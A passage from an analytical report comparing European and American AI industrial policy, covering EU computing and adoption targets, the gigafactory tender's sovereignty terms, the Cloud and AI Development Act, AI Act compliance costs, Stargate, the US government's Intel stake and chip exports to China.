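To reach 15%, Europe would have to multiply its capacity by fifteen. The two targets also count different things, since many data centres do no AI work. Whatever the true growth rate, Europe could comfortably meet one target and miss the other by a wide margin. It could reach 15% without building anything extra if American companies cut back. The share is also an incomplete measure of independence, because it doesn't show who owns the computers or who made the chips.

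| Target | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of firms use cloud computing, big data or AI | 2030 | Use, between an output and an outcome |
| Data-centre capacity at least triples | 2030–2032 | Output |
| Data-centre capacity meets the needs of firms and public bodies | 2035 | Output, at a level that nobody has set |
| 15% of the world's AI computing | 2030 | Output, relative to other countries |
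| At least 13 AI factories in operation | 2026 | Output |
| €20 billion a year of public and private investment in AI | Each year of the 2020s | Money spent |

Officials sometimes state an objective that only describes what a policy instrument does. On a fact page about the Action Plan, the European Commission gives the objective of the AI factories as "train and finetune AI models". This would apply equally to a site that trained models for Europe's hospitals and one that trained models nobody used.

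Outsiders can see when a precise output is late, which they cannot do with a goal like "scientific leadership". In the Action Plan, the European Commission scheduled the official gigafactory call for the last quarter of 2025, but EuroHPC opened it on 30 July 2026. The proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act was due by the end of March 2026 and came out in June. These delays of three to seven months are not serious by the standards of EU legislation.

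### What the auditors found in 2024

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined much of this before the current strategies existed. Its Special Report 08/2024, published in May 2024, assessed how well the Commission had helped to develop AI in Europe under the joint plans of 2018 and 2021. Those plans set a target for total public and private investment of €20 billion from 2018 to 2020, and then €20 billion a year for the following decade.

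The auditors found the target too vague, and out of date because nobody had revised it since 2018. It did not specify how much each member state should contribute. The gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. The Commission had raised its own spending on AI research, but this had not attracted much additional private money. It also lacked the information and powers to coordinate national governments effectively, and had no proper system for tracking what EU-funded AI projects achieved.

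Among other things, the auditors recommended that the Commission reassess the investment target and agree with governments on their contributions, set stronger performance targets and monitor them, consider a capital fund more focused on AI, and do more to turn research results into products. An auditor would make most of these recommendations about any large programme.

Progress on the recommendations about objectives has been slow. In October 2025, seventeen months after the audit, the European Commission wrote that it "will make a proposal" for an investment target. By then it had worked out with the OECD how to measure public and private AI investment. Without consistent measurement, a new target would be no better than the old one. The Commission also planned an AI Observatory to develop indicators of AI's effects on jobs and in each sector.

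In April 2025 the European Commission planned to ask industry and public bodies that year for indicators in each sector, to inform its Apply AI Strategy. Officials held 17 meetings with the sectors, but the strategy was published with actions and without the indicators, which the Observatory was to develop afterwards. The Commission's own handbook recommends developing the indicators first. The longer they take, the less data evaluators will have from before the programmes began.

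### France, Germany and Estonia

The Commission cannot achieve most of these aims without national governments, which have their own strategies. In the Apply AI Strategy, it called on governments to align their strategies with the sectors it had chosen, but they do not currently measure the same things.

France has the most specific adoption targets of the three countries. Under its *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI") plan, launched in July 2025, all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and 50% of the very smallest should use AI by 2030. These targets are clearer than the EU's because they are broken down by company size, so large companies cannot make up for small ones that lag. France also wants strong European developers, of which its own Mistral is the best known. After the Dublin meeting, President Emmanuel Macron called for European AI companies to have computing power, capital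 and customers within Europe, according to Xinhua. Like the Commission, the French government wants both widespread use and home-grown supply, but it has set numerical targets only for use.

The German government chose a different measure in its High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, which aims for AI to account for 10% of the country's economic output by 2030. In principle, this is closer to an outcome than anything in the EU's strategies, because it concerns what the economy produces. But it is unclear what to count. If a carmaker uses AI to plan deliveries, the AI-based output might be the whole car, the cost saving or nothing. Depending on the answer, Germany might have reached 10% already or might never reach it. The target is relevant and has a date, but it is hardly measurable without a definition of AI-based output.

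Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has mostly focused on public services and education. Its first AI strategy, in 2019, included a goal of 50 uses of AI in the public sector by the end of 2020. This is an output target, but it suits a government trying to learn quickly. In 2025 Estonia started AI Leap, a programme to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to AI tools and training, with OpenAI as a partner. Choosing the best available product is sensible for a small country that wants its teenagers to know how to use AI, but it fits poorly with the Commission's request that public bodies build on European products.

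Ireland has a similar reservation, but its reason is that many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Ireland's AI minister, Niamh Smyth, has said that Europe can shape its digital future while "remaining open" to trusted partners, NewsIreland.EU reported.

These differences are partly useful. Danish firms already use AI eight times as often as Romanian ones, so a shared target would be too easy for Denmark or unrealistic for Romania. A government may also know better than Brussels whether its problem is schools, small firms or developers. But the EU has no way to add up the results. If France reaches its 80%, Germany its 10% and Estonia its 50 uses, those figures would not show whether Europe as a whole was on course, and each government could reasonably call its policy a success.

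### Several aims for one technology

The European Commission's best defence against the charge that it has too many aims for AI is that the technology has too many uses for a single aim. Its Apply AI Strategy describes AI as a "production factor", an input to almost everything, alongside traditional inputs. Electricity is also used almost everywhere, and it would be odd to expect electricity policy to have a single objective. In her remarks on the strategy, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that it works sector by sector, focusing on the specific needs of industries and the public sector, and that this keeps policies "targeted and effective".

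Economic theory gives this defence some support. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described "general purpose technologies", such as the steam engine and the computer chip, which spread to many industries, keep improving, and lead their users to invent new things. Better chips make it worth designing new machines, which in turn make it worth improving the chips. But chip makers and machine designers each receive only part of the benefit of their own investment, so both invest too little, and each may wait for the other. A government that supports only developers or only users could waste its money if the other side doesn't invest. On this argument, one policy should cover both adoption and model development.

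The argument is weaker for Europe alone than for the world, because European manufacturers can already rent American models or download Chinese ones without waiting for a European developer. The case for a European supplier in particular therefore rests on security of access, or on the skills that come from building models. Nicole Lemke, of the think tank interface, made the point about skills to Soares and Jahangir. She said Europe does not have to win the race to build the largest models, but needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI. This aim is more modest than leadership and probably more useful, since officials could ask how many engineers a project would train and what those engineers could build afterwards.

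Even if Europe can fully justify having several aims, it still has to decide how to divide money between them. A country needs both power stations and cables, but its engineers still have to work out how much of each to build. The European Commission mostly avoids this kind of decision in its strategies. It called all five areas of the Action Plan "necessary pillars", and in the Apply AI Strategy it used the word "priority" for frontier models without naming anything that was not one. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) called kickstarting the economy "our number one priority", but each of the six aims could be said to serve that goal.

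The EU has nevertheless ranked its aims to some extent, through its spending and its choice of sectors. The European Commission estimates that investment in public supercomputers and AI factories will reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027, compared with around €1 billion for the actions in the Apply AI Strategy. The comparison is rough, because the €10 billion includes national contributions and machines that also serve adopters, and because the innovation hubs have their own budget. Even so, AI adoption has received less money than computing infrastructure, although it is the aim most emphasised in political statements in 2026. The list of sectors has also become shorter, which is an improvement. For its next initiatives, the Commission chose health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, because it believes industrial AI has great potential there and Europe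 has the data. Snabe's non-binding blueprint also focuses on adoption in key sectors by 2030, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026).

Von der Leyen gave the clearest ranking of aims in any of these texts in September 2026, when she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself. EuroHPC had opened the gigafactory tender seven weeks earlier, and in the same speech she counted gigafactories among the things Europe had already done well. An official dividing computing time between a laboratory that wants to train a frontier model and hospitals that want to run an existing one could quote her to defend either choice.

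## Conflicts between the objectives: sovereignty, speed, regulation and regional balance

If Microsoft built a large AI data centre near Frankfurt, it would raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing and move the EU closer to its 15% target. But an American company would own the centre and decide who could use it. Officials use "sovereignty" in at least four senses, and whether the centre would make Europe more independent depends on which one they mean.

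### Four meanings of technological sovereignty

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty loosely, as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". Almost any data centre could meet that definition. Narrower questions are more useful:

- Location: does the building stand in the EU?
- Jurisdiction: can a foreign court or government order the operator to hand over data or cut off a customer?
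- Operational control: who runs the systems, and could they carry on if a foreign partner left?
- Origin: who designed the chips and wrote the software?

The table applies them to two hard cases.

| Is it sovereign by... | German data centre owned and run by a US cloud company | European-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location? | Yes | Yes |
| Jurisdiction? | No, because US law also applies | Yes, unless the owner has a large US business |
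| Operational control? | No | Yes |
| Origin? | No | Not for chips, and only partly for software |

Where servers sit within Europe matters a little, since German authorities can inspect a building in Germany, but moving them to another European city would not stop US authorities from demanding data or prevent a customer from losing access to a service after US sanctions. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities with a valid warrant can demand data from a company under US jurisdiction wherever it stores them. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the study behind its Cloud and AI Development Act, a Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities, though the witness added that this had never happened. The Commission also cites the chief prosecutor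 of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court.

If the US government banned further sales of Nvidia chips, the European-owned centre could keep using the ones it had, but it would fall behind over several years as competitors bought newer ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published export rules that would have limited how many advanced AI chips 17 of the EU's 27 countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply. Switching to another supplier's chips is expensive because most developers program Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own software. Designing the chips gives Nvidia no legal right to the centre's data, but European ownership does not fully protect that data, because the CLOUD Act also applies to foreign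 companies with a large enough presence in the United States.

The greater risk for a hospital is therefore an American operator, while for a government that hopes to train frontier models in 2032 it is a chip embargo. France already treats these risks separately. It requires sensitive data to stay with certified cloud services, but joint ventures between European and American companies can qualify, which allows American software to run under European control.

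### What the gigafactory tender requires

In its tender, EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" over a gigafactory. The terms are strict about location, jurisdiction and operational control, looser about software, and looser still about chips.

Every site must be in an EU country. Each bidder must appoint a coordinator that Europeans effectively control, and the coordinator must lead the project rather than only administer it. EuroHPC counts vetoes, special voting rights and financial ties as possible forms of control, so a European front company with an American backer should not qualify. The coordinator or the host company must run critical systems from within the EU with its own qualified staff. The centre's operating data must stay in the EU, under the law of a member state.

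One clause protects data only from the courts and security agencies of "ineligible" countries, which is oddly narrow because the United States, as an OECD member, is eligible to take part. Other clauses cover all non-EU law, and EuroHPC presumably intends those to prevail.

For software, EuroHPC expects each gigafactory, by its fourth year of operation, to use a cloud and AI system that Europeans control. The system should be open source as far as performance and market requirements allow. For hardware, EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European chips in the second phase, if the bidders judge them mature enough. It also designed the award criteria to favour the most advanced processors on the market, which are mostly American. A bidder could lose points for offering a promising but slower European chip.

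Companies from outside the EU can join a consortium, because EuroHPC accepts that what the centres need "might not be fully available in the EU market". Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that these companies may come from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, and that the purpose is to attract capital.

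### The exception for hyperscalers

A gigafactory will have to sell much of its computing time to private customers, and EuroHPC JU exempts some of the largest from most of these terms. Global anchor customers, including hyperscalers, may keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Amazon, for example, could rent chips in a Spanish gigafactory and resell the computing time on its own terms. Its customers' data would then be about as exposed to an American warrant as data in Amazon's own data centres.

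The operator must still screen the final users of the whole facility, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A public oversight body must approve access agreements with foreign entities that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. These checks can exclude hostile users, but they don't change which laws apply to the data of admitted users.

EuroHPC's reason for the exception is that large cloud companies can help a centre open quickly and earn money before it has enough European customers. According to the European Commission's impact assessment, Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. That forecast covers all data centres, not only those for AI, but a bidder who turned these companies away would give up a large part of the market. In return for the exception, bidders must present a plan to widen their customer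 base over time.

Open Future sees a contradiction in the gigafactory policy, because the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable probably include those whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce. It makes a similar criticism of the funding, since American investors already finance much of the growth in European data centres. It also questions whether European developers will want centres this large. *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) reports similar doubts from panellists at a discussion in Amsterdam. One of them, Leevi Saari, expected engineers at European start-ups to care more about efficiency and ease of use than about sovereignty.

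The Commission's case for "sovereign compute", meaning processing capacity under European control, rests on bargaining power as well as security. European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, while the three leading American providers now hold about 70%. Customers with few alternatives are vulnerable to price rises. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, users reported increases of 800% to 1,500%, according to the Commission. EuroHPC adds the commercial argument that manufacturers and public bodies will move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if they are certain that foreign law cannot reach it. In an early sign of such demand, governments and regulated industries have begun to consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts, according to The News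 International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026).

If that demand were already large, gigafactories would hardly need hyperscalers. The exception therefore makes sense only as a temporary arrangement, in which American customers pay the bills until European ones replace them. But lenders value anchor contracts because they last. A bank that has lent against a ten-year lease will not want the tenant to leave in the fourth year, even if a dozen European start-ups are waiting. EuroHPC could have guarded against this by capping hyperscalers' share of capacity and lowering the cap each year, but its sovereignty terms let the bidder decide how quickly that share falls. A service controlled by an American company is within reach of American law, so for any particular block of chips the trade-off remains for as long as the contract lasts.

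### American chips and the trade deal

In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. That was about €34 billion at the time, more than the expected cost of the whole gigafactory programme, including buildings. The EU has no budget for so many chips and no power to make companies buy them, so the promise is closer to a forecast of private orders. The EU also agreed to work with the United States on adopting American security requirements to stop the technology from leaking to other countries.

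The Commission's letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm should help gigafactory consortia get hardware. The Commission has presented the letters as part of the trade deal with the United States, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

In the short run, these commitments take little sovereignty from Europe that it has not already lost. Any consortium that wanted a competitive centre in 2027 would buy mostly American chips anyway, and reliable access has some value when chips are scarce. Nvidia also depends on Europe, because the factories in Taiwan that make its chips use machines from the Dutch company ASML.

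The conflict would come later, if a European chip designer had a usable product in 2030 and needed a large first customer. A publicly supported gigafactory would be an obvious one, but its operators would have little reason to switch if they had by then trained their staff on Nvidia's software and signed supply agreements for the next generation of chips. Buying American chips first and European ones later is plausible, but the EU has put a figure only on the American chips it intends to buy and has set no date or quantity for the European ones.

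### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act applies similar ideas to the wider cloud market. The European Commission wants it to speed up data centre construction, support research, and give public bodies a common way to judge how sovereign a cloud service is. Each government would assess what level of protection different public tasks need. Unlike many recent proposals, the act has a full impact assessment. The Commission's internal quality reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, approved the assessment in its third opinion, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

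The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of sovereignty. Warso and Irion (2026) calculated in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall into the lowest level. The second level would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving American hyperscalers. The third would generally exclude foreign control, but the Commission could later make an exception for "associated" countries. The sovereignty assessment would cover software but not hardware, so a service could pass even if it ran entirely on American chips. Warso and Irion concluded that the Act was more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it.

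The grading is deliberate. In an answer published by the European Parliament (2026), the Commission said its purpose was to help public bodies buy sovereign services for "the most critical use cases". This is a sensible way to limit a trade-off. European cloud companies usually offer fewer services than the hyperscalers (around 80 at OVHcloud, against about 200 at Amazon), so customers may have to combine several suppliers. A town can reasonably accept that inconvenience for its emergency services but not for its library catalogue.

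*EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) reports on a study that put the cost of cloud sovereignty at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate. The study was promoted by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, which could lose business. The Act could be both expensive and ineffective if public bodies paid for assessments and then kept the same suppliers.

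The European Commission's proposal was still in the legislative process on 18 November 2026. Members of the European Parliament want it to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Large telecom operators broadly welcome Parliament's draft report but object to extending mandatory sovereignty rules to private companies that run critical services (Telecompaper, *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*).

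### The AI Act as a cost and as a selling point

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and barely regulates most others. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and assess the system before they sell it. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the largest models must also test for serious risks, report incidents and secure their systems.

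The law applies to everyone who sells in the EU, including American companies. But compliance has fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. The lower figure is 19% of annual revenue for a start-up that makes €1 million a year, and 0.02% for a company that makes €1 billion.

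Estimates of the total cost are much less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated that the AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the think tank had misread their figures. They said the highest costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to firms that did none of the required work already. A maker of medical devices, for example, would usually have a quality system in place. Both forecasts were based on a draft that Parliament and the Council later changed, so neither is a good guide to what companies pay.

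In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would delay the duties for high-risk AI. The main duties would apply by December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products by August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission wanted the delay partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. It also proposed to extend some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou describe the package as a rollback of legal safeguards in the name of competitiveness. They also report a concern that it would blur the line between scientific research and commercial innovation, which could matter when public computing centres decide who counts as a researcher.

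Supporters of the AI Act argue that trust is itself an industrial aim. A hospital manager who cannot tell a safe diagnostic system from an unsafe one may buy neither, and the maker of the safe one loses a sale. If the law guarantees a minimum standard, good products become easier to sell. The European Commission reports that a lack of trust slows the adoption of digital services, but the causes it lists include customers' inability to audit their suppliers and doubts about where their data is stored. The AI Act only partly addresses these problems.

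Danish firms use AI far more than Romanian ones under the same EU rules, so the AI Act can explain little of that gap, whether it burdens firms or builds trust. Skills, company size and existing technology are more likely causes. The comparison doesn't show whether developers would have built more in Europe without the Act.

The shortage of technical standards is a problem of timing, so it was reasonable to propose a delay while experts finished them. But a delay does not resolve how much protection to require, which is a real trade-off because some checks cost money even when everyone knows how to carry them out. A delay also harms industry, since companies that prepared early have paid for an advantage that arrives late, and after one postponement others may wait to see if there will be another.

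### A few large sites or many smaller ones

Training frontier models favours large sites, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results and sit idle if the connection is slow. The chips can be spread over several data centres, as they were for Google's first Gemini model, but only with very fast links. Commercial operators also cluster to get good fibre connections and be near customers, and a larger site spreads the cost of its power supply and cooling over more machines. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland account for 65% of the EU's data centre market, according to the European Commission.

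EU politics favours more sites. Governments have to help pay for the gigafactories, and ministers can defend that spending more easily if the site is in their own country. This helps to explain why national officials insisted on allowing projects that span several countries.

The drawback of that compromise is that a project covering several countries can have a main site a quarter smaller than a single-site project and still qualify for the same maximum EU contribution. EuroHPC JU measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Under the tender, a large gigafactory on one site must eventually reach 100,000 of them. If the project covers several countries, the main site needs only 75,000, as long as the other sites make up the difference. EuroHPC generally divides its money in proportion to the chips at each site, so in the first phase a centre with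 40,000 would get four-fifths and a partner with 10,000 would get one-fifth. To qualify, the smaller site must perform a useful function for the main one, such as backup or balancing the workload.

Building data centres outside the established hubs can also be faster, because the hubs are running short of power. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2025. Fear of overloading the grid led to what the European Commission calls a de facto moratorium on new applications in Dublin, which has reportedly held up €8–10 billion of investment. A region with spare electricity might have a data centre running before Dublin could connect one to the grid.

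The Commission's argument about distance is weaker for most AI services. The Commission points out that a signal takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. The difference could matter for automated trading or for controlling a robot, but nobody would notice it while waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer.

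Through the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission wants to triple data centre capacity and balance it across countries. The act would create acceleration zones, where developers would get faster permits and help with grid connections. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecom operators, warned that the zones could favour big, centralised sites and crowd out smaller projects elsewhere. It wants the faster procedures to apply everywhere. Its members would benefit from that, since they hope to build a network of smaller centres, but the conflict they describe is real. If officials speed up permits wherever large projects are easiest to build, they will probably attract more capacity to places that already have plenty.

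Scale and regional balance conflict when training models near the frontier, but very little when running them, because many medium-sized centres can serve users well and can be built where there is electricity. Building sites one after another would not remove the conflict in training, since each new generation of models needs a large cluster of recent chips. Eighteen governments have joined the purchase, but EuroHPC will select at most seven projects, so some ministers will have to accept computing time in another country. For most purposes, their researchers and companies could use it just as well as computing time at home.

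## Industry-led and government-led policy: the United States and Europe compared

Commentators often call American AI policy industry-led and European policy government-led. Some of the main cases fit these labels badly. The US government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, while private companies will pay for about two-thirds of the construction of Europe's gigafactories. Four narrower questions are more useful:

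1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who picks the projects?
3. Who pays, and who bears the loss if a project fails?
4. Who owns the result?

A single programme can divide responsibility between the government and private actors. When a government subsidises home insulation, for example, it sets the goal and pays part of the bill, but householders choose the work and own the result.

### Dominance as an objective

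The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 with the stated aim of "global dominance" in AI, which officials expected to bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The plan has three broad pillars and 30 areas of action, ranging from permits for chip factories to biosecurity and fake evidence in court, so it is at least as broad as the Commission's. It does not bind federal agencies, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out, but the three executive orders that President Trump signed alongside it do. These orders cover permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that the government buys.

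Dominance does poorly on most of the tests for a clear objective. It is unclear what change officials want. On a web page about the White House's *AI Action Plan*, they wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. In the plan itself, they also sought the most powerful systems, the most creative uses, and worldwide adoption of American technology. A country could achieve one of these without the others. For instance, a free Chinese model could spread further than a better American one.

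The plan sets no numerical target or deadline for dominance either. According to the plan, the United States already led the world in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, so the country may have met the objective before the policy began. An evaluator would have to estimate how much of that lead the country would have lost without the policy before crediting it with any success.

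The US AI Action Plan is meant to benefit "the American people", but most of its immediate help goes to companies. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) reports that one critic called it a "Silicon Valley wishlist". DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that officials consulted industry beforehand. The day after publication, the White House released *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of compliments from technology executives. Companies were not the only ones who could contribute, however, as officials had also received more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

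The American plan is clearer about trade-offs than anything from Brussels. It names some of what the administration would give up, starting with "red tape and onerous regulation". RCR Wireless reported that the administration also promoted shorter environmental reviews and the use of federal land, including contaminated sites, for data centres. An official choosing between a faster permit and a longer review therefore knows which one the president prefers, while European officials rarely get that much guidance.

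### Where the money comes from

Private companies make most American investment decisions. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they would spend some €30 billion, the expected cost of the whole gigafactory programme, in about 15 days. The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because the American figure also covers data centres outside the United States and Amazon's warehouses.

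These companies set their own goals and choose their own projects. They own most, but not all, of what they build. Meta, for example, will own 20% of two data centre projects expected to cost $41 billion and will lease the facilities.

Shareholders would bear the first losses, and the companies already have less cash to absorb them. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. If demand falls far enough short of expectations, lenders and suppliers will lose money too, as may households whose electricity bills help pay for new power lines.

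### Stargate

Stargate is mainly a private project, although Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. The heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined him and said they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The federal government did not promise any of the money, but it offered prestige and help with energy and permits.

The Stargate name now covers several sites with different owners. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI in Texas. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026).

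Stargate's planned scale is far beyond anything in Europe. Epoch AI projects that the New Mexico site will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028, 51 times what a large European gigafactory must eventually reach. The site is still under construction. In July 2026, 18 months after the project's launch, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) described serious risks to the project and doubts that its organisers could turn the $500 billion plan into working infrastructure.

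Governments can still stop or delay a project they do not pay for. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Texas gave the supplier of the Vantage campus a permit for 620 gas engines totalling 2.6 gigawatts. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The state had just resumed such approvals after a two-month pause, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until new safeguards were in place. OpenAI's plans for the site therefore depend on state officials, who cannot be directed by a federal AI strategy.

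### What Washington pays for

The federal government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are small sums for companies of that size, but a military buyer can ask for things ordinary customers do not, such as models that run on classified networks.

Two American research programmes resemble European ones more closely. One of them, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers computing time, data and models that their universities could not afford. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the National Science Foundation began in January 2024 with a pilot that relied partly on donations from companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Officials set the programme's goal and choose among researchers' proposals, while companies supply much of the equipment.

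Trump created the second programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order instructed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. It gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to demonstrate a first version of the system on at least one of them. The department's larger goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This goal has a number and a date, but there is no agreed way to measure it, which is also true of Germany's target of 10% of output from AI.

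Much more money is available for chip factories. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, plus a tax credit. Companies proposed the factories, and officials decided which ones to support. Intel won one of the largest awards.

### The government as a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining award into shares. According to Intel's published terms, the government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Of that sum, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with trusted chips.

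The US government became a large shareholder in Intel but got very little control for its money. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's holding in its own foundry business (the part that manufactures chips) falls below 51%. That option discourages Intel from selling its factories, which fits the aim of making advanced chips in America. But the government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits, which was one of its means of holding Intel to the original purpose.

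The government's Intel shares have done well, though not steadily. They were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). At the end of November they were worth close to $25 billion, still nearly three times what the government had paid. The share price is an imperfect measure of success, though it is exact and easy to look up, because it tracks Intel's expected profits, which could rise if the company closed a loss-making American factory.

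Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed the deal from the start as an affront to free enterprise. In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026), he criticised the government's growing collection of such stakes as risky. According to court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit, reported in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel that turning down the offer "will have consequences", and the board approved terms that it found unattractive. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won improvements, including the immediate release of the grants. If the shareholder's account is right, this was a more forceful intervention than anything the EU has tried in AI, where companies are free not to bid.

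The idea of public stakes has spread beyond chips. In June 2026 Trump spoke favourably of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to American public funds, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported. Such a stake would give the public part of the profits, but on terms like Intel's it would not give the government a say in what the companies build.

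### Selling chips to China and withholding them

American aims conflict most visibly over chips. The Action Plan calls for exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on sales to rivals. These aims are compatible only if the government can tell who will use the chips, which is hard when a company in China can rent chips in Singapore over the internet.

Officials have also disagreed about selling to China directly. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry, because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips remain its customers and help to pay for its next designs. The opposing argument is that computing power is scarce in China, so every chip sold there helps a rival to catch up. The government also had a financial interest. Under a deal between Huang and Trump, it was to collect 25%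 of the value of Nvidia's sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older chip, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is more than the 700,000 chips that seven gigafactories with 100,000 each would hold, though the suppliers may not have completed all the sales. The approvals included chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The official in charge of export controls had pressed staff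 to work faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The department changed direction on 16 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the administration was divided over how to regulate such sales. The next day Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China, although the government had already approved them for sale. Three days after that, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older chips needed no further restrictions.

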